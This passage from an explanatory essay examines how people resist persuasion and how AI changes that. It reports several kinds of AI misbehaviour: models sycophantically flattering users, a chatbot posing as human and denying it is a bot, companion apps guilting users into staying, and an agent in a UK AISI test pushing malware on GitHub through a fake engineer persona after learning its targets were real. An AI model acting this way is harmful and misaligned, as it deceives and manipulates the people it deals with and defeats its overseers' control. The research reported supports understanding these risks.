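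Participants were more careful about what they would repeat in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts about their theory and said how likely they were to share them. After conversations against a theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations promoting a theory raised that share by less than nine points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hold back because sharing something false could damage their reputation.

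## Resisting flattery and false friendship

A listener can look for faults in an argument, but a compliment contains little to check, and she would usually like it to be true. Suppose a junior colleague tells a manager that her talk was the best he has heard all year. She may wonder whether he wants something, such as a promotion. If he says the same to every manager, she learns nothing about her talk from his praise. She has better reason to trust the colleague who once helped her rewrite a report, because he gave up an evening to do it.

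Psychologists use the term "ingratiation" for trying to win someone's favour through praise, agreement or small kindnesses. Chatbots also praise and agree with users a great deal, and they can keep a conversation going for as long as the user likes.

### How well people see through flattery

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined earlier studies and found that ingratiation, such as flattery, slightly raised people's ratings of someone's performance and had a larger positive effect on how much they liked that person. The effects varied with the tactic and how transparent it seemed.

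Asking what a flatterer wants weakens the effect of flattery but doesn't remove it. Medical Economics describes an experiment by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta in which 55 students received an overly flattering advertisement from a shop. They discounted the praise because the shop obviously wanted their business, but some of their initial good impression remained. That impression predicted their later behaviour towards the shop better than their considered opinion did.

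Flattery works less well on onlookers than on the person being flattered. A researcher writing in Fortune (2016) summarises earlier findings that bosses tend to like employees who ingratiate themselves, while colleagues who see it tend to dislike them. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports studies with 4,612 participants, in which onlookers often thought a leader who granted favours to flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery. The person praised enjoys having her good opinion of herself confirmed, whereas onlookers tend to think about what the flatterer stands to gain.

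The studies show that onlookers are more suspicious of flattery than the person receiving it, but not that they are more often right, since an employee who praises his boss may sincerely admire him. Still, a sceptical colleague can warn someone who is enjoying the praise too much, and conversations with chatbots usually have no onlookers to give that warning.

### How models come to agree with their users

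Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. The best-known explanation is that the people whose ratings guide a model's tuning slightly prefer answers that agree with them. Developers train a second program, called a reward model or preference model, to score answers by predicting the raters' choices, and then tune the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

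Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had built for training. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and calculated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

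Tuning can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that raters choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. A standard reward model would then score it higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. In a common form of tuning, the effect on the assistant's behaviour is

$$\text{odds of agreeing after tuning}=\text{odds before}\times e^{0.24/\beta}$$

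where β is a setting that limits how far tuning can move the model from its starting point. If β is 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold. An assistant that agreed half the time before tuning would agree about 92% of the time afterwards, although raters preferred agreement only 56% of the time. (The 56% and the value of β are illustrations.)

When Sharma and colleagues selected answers using the preference model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, possibly because the model also rewarded qualities other than agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier research often left it unclear whether the scores, the tuning method or both caused increases in sycophancy.

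More recently, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) questioned whether raters' preferences are the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they tested three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then imitated example answers, and then learned from preferences. The table shows average scores for the three models.

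| Behaviour | After learning to predict text | After example answers | After preference tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference tuning made little difference to sycophancy on average. It raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by about four points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may come more from developers' choice of training text and example answers than from raters' taste for agreement. Their models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them, so the largest commercial models may have developed differently.

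Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two behaviours arise at different stages of training. After learning to predict text, every model they tested already gave weight to a claim in the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. Abandoning an answer after a bare objection was largely absent until later training. This second finding conflicts with the first row of the table, perhaps because Yang and colleagues' objections came with reasons and citations, and their models wrote free answers instead of choosing from a list.

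Most of the fully trained models that Yao and colleagues tested gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones when an objection included a different answer. A user who says "I think it's B" and receives an apology therefore learns very little about whether she was right. When Sharma and colleagues challenged Claude 1.3, an old model, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

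### Sycophancy in personal advice

Users who ask for personal advice can seldom look up the right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models did so 48% more than people did, which seems to mean 48 percentage points above a human rate of 39%.

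The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone had left a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

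Reddit users may be unusually harsh, though Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges. The 48-point difference also leaves out answers that did not clearly endorse or reject the user's actions, and a typical model gave such answers most of the time. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. They included GPT-5 but also models that were already old, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, and developers have since replaced most of the tested models.

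Researchers are still working out what counts as sycophancy. Someone grieving over a broken friendship may need sympathy, so *FIGS* (2026) distinguishes acknowledging a person's feelings from endorsing an unsupported claim. *SPINE* (2026) tests whether models give way during exchanges of up to 25 turns, which are closer to a real argument than the single objection in most earlier tests.

### Effects on people in a quarrel

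Cheng and colleagues then tested how this agreement affects people. In two experiments with 1,605 participants, each person imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel from Reddit and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

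| Difference between supportive and critical replies (scale of 1 to 7) | First imagined quarrel | Second imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. After critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after supportive ones. This may be partly because supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

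These experiments had no neutral adviser, so the difference could have arisen because support made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them doubt themselves, or both. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The researchers assessed intentions and letters but did not check whether anyone made peace.

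The results nevertheless show that people's view of their own behaviour depends heavily on which side the adviser takes. Yang and colleagues cite other experiments in which sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme, increased their overconfidence and misled novices solving problems.

In the real quarrels, participants rated the supportive adviser's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also trusted its competence and integrity more. Developers who judge a model by users' satisfaction therefore have a reason to leave the flattery in.

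Telling people that the adviser was an AI did not protect them either. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its answer was worse, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much. The influence came from the model's endorsement of what they had done. A warm, chatty tone affected their judgement no differently from a neutral one, so learning to distrust phrases such as "I'm here for you" would give people little protection.

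### Do users notice?

Many people apparently do not notice when an adviser is biased. According to the preprint, participants who discussed real quarrels described the supportive and critical versions of the adviser as "objective", "fair" or free from bias about equally often, although the side each version would take was fixed before the conversation began. In the second experiment, people who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly influenced by its support.

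This is indirect evidence, because people can find an answer fair and still suspect that it flatters them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on sycophancy for mostly measuring what models do without asking how people perceive it. A direct test would show people several answers, some flattering, and ask which they would discount. It could also compare users with onlookers reading the same conversation, as the studies of office flattery did.

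### A week with a false friend

Criminals already use false friendship on an industrial scale. In a romance-baiting scam, someone sends a message that seems meant for another person, spends weeks becoming the target's friend or partner, and then recommends a fraudulent investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to take part. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff contacted targets and built their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to polish and translate messages.

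The researchers then tested whether a chatbot could build trust on its own. They asked 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, to spend a week exchanging WhatsApp messages with two new acquaintances, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers did not know that one acquaintance was a program running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It split its replies into short messages, added small spelling mistakes, waited before answering and denied being an AI. The human partners were university staff who had received six hours of training in scammers' methods.

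On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) complied with the chatbot's request and four (18%) with the human partner's. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the chatbot, which one called "a very good listener", but they did not find it significantly more reliable. They had sent it 70–80% of their messages.

Gressel and colleagues describe the difference in compliance as significant, but with so few people, whether it is depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the chatbot's, six people obeyed only the chatbot and none obeyed only the human. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four refused the chatbot, the split would be seven to one, and the probability would be about 7%. The chatbot's compliance rate of ten out of 22 is compatible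 with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 65%.

A larger sample would not remove the study's other problems. The chatbot recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, which may have been less useful. The human partners did the job as part of their normal work and did not have the months of practice that real scammers have. Ten of the 32 people who began the study dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

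The study was small, but it shows that a chatbot can keep up a human identity for a week with people who had no warning. Some volunteers became suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the chatbot forgot someone's name, it said it had a bad memory, and the volunteer accepted the excuse.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew something all along. That might explain why the clues suddenly seemed obvious, but not why so many volunteers were right, since guessing would have been correct only about half the time. The messages must have contained usable signs of a machine, which the volunteers had explained away. Similarly, in the small study in Ramos's review, people recognised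 chatbots far more often when they knew they might meet one.

Asking the chatbot directly did not work. The researchers gave the chatbot's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model questions such as "Are you a bot?" 20 times, but no model ever disclosed that it was one.

### Companion chatbots and long use

Many people form attachments to chatbots they know are machines. Companion apps offer a character that acts as a friend or partner, and people also confide in general assistants. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance.

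In 2025, Julian De Freitas and his co-authors reported experiments in which talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did and more than watching videos did. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the improvement. Measurements taken soon after a conversation cannot show whether someone who relies on a companion for a year will see less of her friends.

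The evidence on longer use is mostly correlational. In another study from 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. By the end, those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but participants chose how long to use it each day, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The study also could not show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because all of them had one.

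The most serious reported harms come from individual cases. Yang and colleagues mention delusions that chatbots reinforced, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, some of which led to lawsuits against OpenAI. Such cases justify investigation, but they can't show how often these harms occur or what would have happened without the chatbot.

Some companion apps also pressure users to stay. De Freitas and two co-authors found that when users said goodbye to popular apps, more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments, these tactics made people stay and send more messages, largely out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. At least some users therefore noticed the pressure, which makes it unlike the flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

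### When attention costs almost nothing

A chatbot's patience, unlike a friend's, is not evidence of goodwill. Maynard calls its friendliness "warmth without stakes" because a chatbot cannot be hurt or disappointed. Attention still appears in machine text, and people evidently still respond to it, so it fails the test of transfer only because it is no longer a valid sign of goodwill. A lonely user may still benefit from the conversation, and would be mistaken only if she took the chatbot's patience as a reason to believe its advice.

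Attention was never a perfect sign of sincere interest among people, since human scammers also spend weeks on their targets. But the effort required protected some targets. Gressel and colleagues' informants said that operators dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts, because winning their trust would take too much work. A program could keep writing to all of these people.

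For now, cost gives some protection. Insiders told the researchers that using trafficked workers was cheaper than paying for a model to run the conversations. If models become the cheaper option, scammers will have less reason to give up on a target who is slow to trust them.

It is easier to check whether a chatbot praises everybody than whether a person does. One of the tests that Yang and colleagues used includes quarrels retold from the other party's side, and counts a model as sycophantic if it tells both parties they were not at fault. A user who has quarrelled with her sister can do the same by opening a new conversation and describing the quarrel as her sister would. If the chatbot now takes the sister's side, its earlier support depended on who was asking and is not evidence that the user was right.

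## Checking with other people, and what happens outside the laboratory

A user who has quarrelled with her sister could also ask a friend who knows them both. The friend may have seen how the quarrel began, whereas a chatbot has only what she typed. People rely on each other to check particular claims and to learn whom to trust. They can also discover a lie long after someone told it and warn others who have not heard it yet.

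### Reputation and gossip

Suppose a builder charges a customer for repairs he never made. If she tells ten neighbours, he may lose eleven customers instead of one. Gossip therefore gives him more to lose by lying. It can also make him more likely to be caught, since neighbours who compare their bills may notice a pattern that none of them would have noticed alone.

Gossip can also be false. A rival builder has reason to spread the same story whether or not it is true, so the neighbours still have to consider who is telling them and why. Reputation restrains only people who keep the same name. A builder can leave a bad reputation behind by moving to another town and trading under a new name, and anyone who can open a new account on the internet can do much the same.

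### When three witnesses count as one

Asking several people helps only if they have separate reasons for what they say. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge into town is closed. Three neighbours then tell her it is, and each is four times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. (These numbers are inventions.) If each neighbour went to look, and their mistakes are unrelated, she should multiply the odds by four for each of them:

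$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 4\times 4\times 4\approx 7.1$$

This is a probability of about 88%. But if one man went to look and the three neighbours are repeating whatever he told them, she has only his evidence:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 4\approx 0.44$$

The probability that the bridge is closed is now about 31%, so it is probably open. The neighbours might use the same words in both cases, so to find out which calculation applies, she has to ask each of them how they know.

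Many cases fall in between. If neighbours repeat a rumour only when they find it plausible, their repeating it adds a little evidence. Three people who each looked at the bridge through the same fog may all have made the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Institutions have turned these precautions into rules. Courts restrict hearsay (second-hand testimony) partly because lawyers cannot question the person who originally made the claim. Many newspapers want a second source before they publish a serious allegation, and a careful editor asks whether the second source heard it from the first. Scientists repeat experiments with new participants for the same reason. The two papers about the JudgeGPT website probably share data, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

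These rules often fail in practice. Ten newspapers may print the same story because they all bought it from one news agency, and a reader who counts the newspapers will think she has ten sources.

### Why Mercier thinks mass persuasion mostly fails

Mercier (2017) thinks people's defences against one another work well enough that attempts to persuade whole populations usually fail. In *How Gullible Are We?*, he reviews research on religion, propaganda, political campaigns, advertising and rumours, and concludes that such messages are much less influential than most people suppose. He finds that people are especially reluctant to accept beliefs that would lead them to act against their own interests, and that when they do accept a false message, they usually do so because it fits what they already believed.

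He explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that someone who sees an advertisement on the underground knows little about the advertiser's competence and suspects a conflict of interest. The advertisement is also too short to make much of an argument. She can therefore rely only on plausibility checking, and will mostly ignore whatever conflicts with her existing views.

Mercier's most extreme example is the treatment of prisoners in the Korean War. Their captors starved them, beat them and made them read Mao for hours, yet hardly any became communists. He recalls that two went to China. The usual figure for Americans who did so is 21, which is still a tiny share of several thousand prisoners. He also dismisses the story that cinemas could sell more Coca-Cola by flashing its name on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, because the man behind it made it up.

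He agrees with his interviewer that people generally stop changing their minds when they are tired or distracted, which would be a sensible precaution. But in Petty, Wells and Brock's experiment on tuition fees, distraction made students more receptive to weak arguments, so this precaution is not reliable.

Better evidence comes from elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes work by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments on American general elections and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the effect on turnout was small. When researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds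 for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

Commercial advertising is a little more effective. A review of several hundred estimates found that spending 1% more on advertising typically raised sales by about 0.1% in the short term. A company can profit from an effect of this size without changing many customers' minds.

### Odd beliefs that change little

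Many people believe in elaborate conspiracies, which seems strange if people are so hard to fool. Mercier explains this by distinguishing intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. An intuitive belief guides behaviour automatically. If Mercier's wife tells him she will be at home tonight, he plans accordingly. People can be just as sure of a reflective belief, but it has little effect on what they do. Mercier is certain that the Earth is spinning at great speed, for example, but this belief doesn't make him feel carsick.

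He thinks most conspiracy theories are reflective beliefs. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents is likely to be frightened and keep quiet. But people who say that an all-powerful intelligence agency organised a terrorist attack often say so in public, without seeming to fear that the agency will kill them. Such beliefs may even benefit believers by making them look well informed to their friends.

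Mercier thinks people more often reject something true than accept something false. Nearly all people who refuse vaccines, for example, have heard the correct information somewhere. Simon and Altay cite a review of experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at telling true news from false but were too sceptical of the true news. People are too trusting in lie-detection experiments, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on what they are judging.

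### Con men and shamans

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, an anthropological review of Mercier's 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, accepts that people are less gullible than many scholars have claimed. But it disputes his view that deception is therefore rare and usually unsuccessful. The failure of propaganda aimed at millions of strangers is weak evidence about deception in small societies, where people had to deal with deceivers they knew.

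The review's best evidence comes from Mercier's own book. A man told Mercier that he was a doctor who had lost his wallet and needed 20 euros for a taxi to the hospital. Mercier gave him the money and was never repaid. He explains that it is socially awkward to call a respectable-looking stranger a fraud. In the 1850s the American swindler Samuel Thompson used the same awkwardness to steal watches. He pretended to be an old acquaintance and asked people whether they trusted him with their watches. According to the review, however, every society has conventions of this kind and people willing to exploit them.

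The review also points to secret societies, sorcerers and shamans. The anthropologist Manvir Singh argues that shamans compete to convince people that they can influence events such as illness and the weather. On this account, sceptical audiences encourage shamans to give more elaborate performances instead of putting an end to false claims. The review says that vigilance may likewise have made deception in general more sophisticated rather than rare.

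Some of these examples are not clearly deception. The review quotes an account of blacksmith clans in West Africa whose members encourage others to believe in their occult powers but generally believe in these powers themselves. They still persuade people of something false, so the example counts against the idea that vigilance reliably filters out falsehood.

Mercier has replied to similar objections, though not to this review. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that setting aside reflective beliefs was "a little bit of a bait-and-switch", he answered that people sensibly check a claim less carefully when being wrong would do them little harm. He conceded that such beliefs can still do great harm to society. He also accepted that people's defences evolved for a different world, but said the mismatch is modest. He compared it to diet, where people surrounded by cheap, tempting food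 eat too much, but even most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they should.

His reply works better for rumours about distant politicians than for the false doctor, because the victim of a swindle acts on his belief and is harmed as a result. But fraud can succeed even when most people resist it. If a swindler writes to 100,000 people and 99.95% of them ignore him, he still has 50 victims, which could be enough to live well on, although an average effect that close to zero would be disastrous for a political campaign.

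### More text for the same readers

Simon and Altay apply Mercier's reasoning to AI. A false article can influence people only if they see it, and they have limited time. The internet already contains far more falsehood than anyone reads, and the people who consume most of it generally go looking for it. Producing more will change little unless these readers want more than they can already find. Improving its quality may not make it much more persuasive either, because a real photograph with a false caption is often convincing enough.

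They also think the source matters more than the quality of the content. A shaky video shot on an old phone and broadcast by the BBC will influence more people than a polished one from an unknown account. News organisations have strong reasons to protect this advantage, since competitors would gladly expose one that used AI to mislead its audience.

Writing after the large experiments on political conversations, Simon (2026) accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that models can persuade people, but he calls this the "easy" part, because a persuader first has to get someone's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This would be a useful saving for a campaign, but far smaller than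 the very low cost of generating text might suggest.

The argument from attention applies best to propagandists who have to find an audience, and much less to a company whose chatbot already has millions of users, because those users come to it with questions. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and 27% trusted it for that purpose. They expect people to give models more of the trust they give experts as the models become more accurate and more widely used. If so, a chatbot could become one of the trusted outlets on which their argument depends.

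### One operator, many voices

Language models also make it easier to fake agreement. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how one operator might control thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory, interests and writing style. The personas could join different online communities and appear to reach the same opinion independently. Identical messages often exposed older networks of automated accounts, but these personas would not need to post them.

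In the bridge example, one operator making a claim from a thousand accounts is worse than three neighbours repeating what one man saw. If the operator would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the thousand posts leave the probability at 10%. But a reader who mistook even three of the accounts for independent witnesses would put it at 88%.

Propagandists may gain more by making a view seem widely held than by getting people to believe any particular lie. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) examines people who make political content in India and people who try to counter propaganda in Taiwan. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious and were trying to persuade rather than deceive. The Taiwanese defenders saw deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how common certain narratives seemed.

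The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe are still largely a projection. Their paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), concludes that the components already exist, but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It distinguishes swarms from groups of fake accounts that people still direct, even if AI writes the messages.

The evidence about AI-written propaganda is firmer. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It had mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The change was easy to date because the site accidentally left the model's notes in some articles, such as one explaining that the article favoured Republicans.

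The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about Ukraine from before or after the change. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, and readers found the site just as credible. Wack and colleagues could not measure whether the site changed the minds of its actual readers.

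Most of these articles were probably there to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that its invented stories would seem more credible. One invented story, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress. Simon and Altay are right that AI cannot easily borrow the BBC's reputation, but it can help create an outlet that looks respectable to someone who has never heard of that outlet.

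Journalists and researchers exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. Within months, similar sites named after other American cities had appeared. The operators had little reputation to lose and could start again cheaply.

*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) found similar traces, including leaked instructions and repeated text, in articles from another influence campaign. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and videos that exaggerated Iran's military strength. These cases show that governments use the technology, but not how many people it persuades.

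Copied propaganda may also affect chatbots' answers. According to Schroeder and colleagues, a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human visitors, apparently so that programs collecting training text will find them. A reader who asks a chatbot to confirm something she read on one of these sites might receive the same claim from the same source.

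Chatbot deception is also harder for other people to catch because the conversations are private. Rivals and journalists can hear a politician lie in a speech and object, but nobody else sees a chatbot mislead a user, and the next user may receive a different answer. The misled user can still show the conversation to a friend, but only if something makes her want a second opinion.

### A fake engineer on GitHub

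In July 2026 an AI agent invented an independent witness during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. An agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs and using websites. According to AISI's *Incident Report* from August, the agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

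In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software on the code-sharing website GitHub. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters report, describes the incident from the perspective of Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He was looking for projects to contribute to when he noticed that a user called miraholt31 had proposed a change to a network-scanning program. He posted a warning that the change contained hidden malware.

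The agent used the miraholt31 account to reply that the change was harmless. It also created a second account, posing as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree with miraholt31 and press the software's maintainer to accept the change. The two detailed replies made Demir wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He then asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicions, and he stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

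Brandt's opinion added no evidence, because it came from the same agent as the code. It still weakened Demir's confidence, as agreement from a real engineer would have. The project's openness helped protect it, because a stranger could inspect the code and post a warning that the maintainer would see. Demir did not recognise he was dealing with a machine, but he didn't need to, because he could check the code itself.

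AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet and had switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so the case does not show how publicly available models behave. A mistake in the instructions also made the task harder in some runs. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

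In August AISI was unsure whether the agent had treated its targets as part of a fictional exercise. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that further analyses published by AISI and Anthropic in October found that the model had continued its attack after receiving information that its targets were real. Anthropic called this a serious failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not behave as its developers intended. Anthropic also said that when it replayed the situation with newer models, they began the same attack far less often.

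### Elections and fraud

There is little evidence so far that AI-generated falsehoods change election results. Before the American election of 2024, some voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Tech Policy Press puts the number of voters at up to 20,000, but also reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results that year. Fortune (2024) describes a BBC investigation of more than 300 fake videos attributed to Russian actors. Most attracted few real viewers on X, where bots accounted for most of their tens of thousands of apparent views.

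Older propaganda had similar trouble finding an audience. In a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who cite this research, think AI could overcome some of the limits of that operation, which relied on human staff.

Campaigns themselves now use fabricated videos. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement in which the Texas politician James Talarico appears to speak on camera, although he never filmed it. The Republican Party's Senate campaign organisation, which already had an audience, produced the advertisement. Simon and Altay's argument about trusted sources is less reassuring when the trusted source is the one misleading people. Information about how campaigns use AI is so scarce that researchers writing for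 Brookings built their own archive of examples.

Fraud is harder to assess. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded over $12.5 billion in reported losses for 2024, about 25% more than for 2023, although the number of reports hardly changed. The share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Better machine-written messages could have contributed, but so could changes in the types of scam or in who reports them. The total does not separate out scams that used AI, and many victims would not know whether theirs did. The romance scammers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to polish and translate messages, so even a scam that used AI may have depended mainly on people.

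### Why experiments find larger effects

In the political experiments, nine minutes of conversation with a model moved opinions by about nine points, but researchers had paid the participants to take part. AISI says it remains unclear how far people would choose to have such long, detailed conversations outside an experiment. If only 2% of voters did, and their opinions moved by nine points as in the laboratory, the average change among all voters would be 0.18 points.

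Experiments also usually present one side at a time. During a campaign, a voter who hears from one party's chatbot may hear from the other party's the next day, as well as from her family and the evening news, and the effects of these messages could largely cancel out. The effects also fade. A month after the British participants talked to GPT-4o, only about two-fifths of the effect remained.

Small effects are also hard to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* in the share of people who vote for a candidate, researchers need roughly this many people in each of two groups, where *p* is the candidate's usual share:

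$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{16\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.01^2}=40{,}000$$

The figures are for a one-percentage-point change in an evenly divided electorate. A poll of 1,000 people could easily miss a change that small, although it can decide a close election. A study that finds no detectable effect on an election is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

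Laboratory experiments can also underestimate influence. A fraudster can pick out the people who respond and keep writing to them for weeks, whereas most experiments recruit a broad sample for a single session. Schroeder and colleagues worry about personas that stay in a community for years and gradually change what its members regard as normal. Researchers would struggle to measure this slow change, particularly if nearly everyone they could use for comparison had met the same personas.

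## Learning new defences against machine text

People have had to learn defences against new kinds of influence before. In 1974 Thomas Robertson and John Rossiter interviewed American boys about television commercials. About half of the six- and seven-year-olds understood that commercials try to persuade people, compared with nearly all of the ten- and eleven-year-olds. The boys who understood this also trusted commercials less.

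Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described this kind of learning in their 1994 persuasion knowledge model. They argue that people gradually learn who tries to influence them, why, and with what tactics, and that this knowledge changes what a message means to them. A shopper who hears "only two left" may at first take it as a fact about the shop's stock. Once she recognises it as a sales tactic, she takes it mainly as a sign that the shop wants her to hurry.

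People don't always use this knowledge when they need it. In 1988 Merrie Brucks and two co-authors found that nine- and ten-year-olds who knew a lot about advertising objected to commercials mainly when something reminded them of what they knew. Adults may have the same difficulty with chatbots. Someone might know that companies can program a chatbot to sell things, but not think of it when asking one about a rash.

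### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

People can learn from a source's errors only if they discover them soon enough for the lesson to be useful and can tell where each error came from. A cook who asks a chatbot how to thicken a sauce will know within minutes whether the advice was good. Someone who asks how to invest her pension may wait thirty years, and by then too much else will have affected the result for her to tell how much the advice mattered. If a chatbot gives her the wrong date for a battle, she may never find out. Maynard similarly expects feedback to help only when users notice it and can attribute it to the AI.

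The errors that users notice are also unrepresentative. A nurse will catch many of a chatbot's mistakes about nursing but few of its mistakes about tax law, so she could easily conclude that it is better at tax law. The cause of an error can be even harder to identify. The students repeatedly misled by Jones and colleagues' chatbot knew how often it had been wrong, but they found honest mistakes almost as plausible an explanation as deliberate deception.

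### Doubting more without judging better

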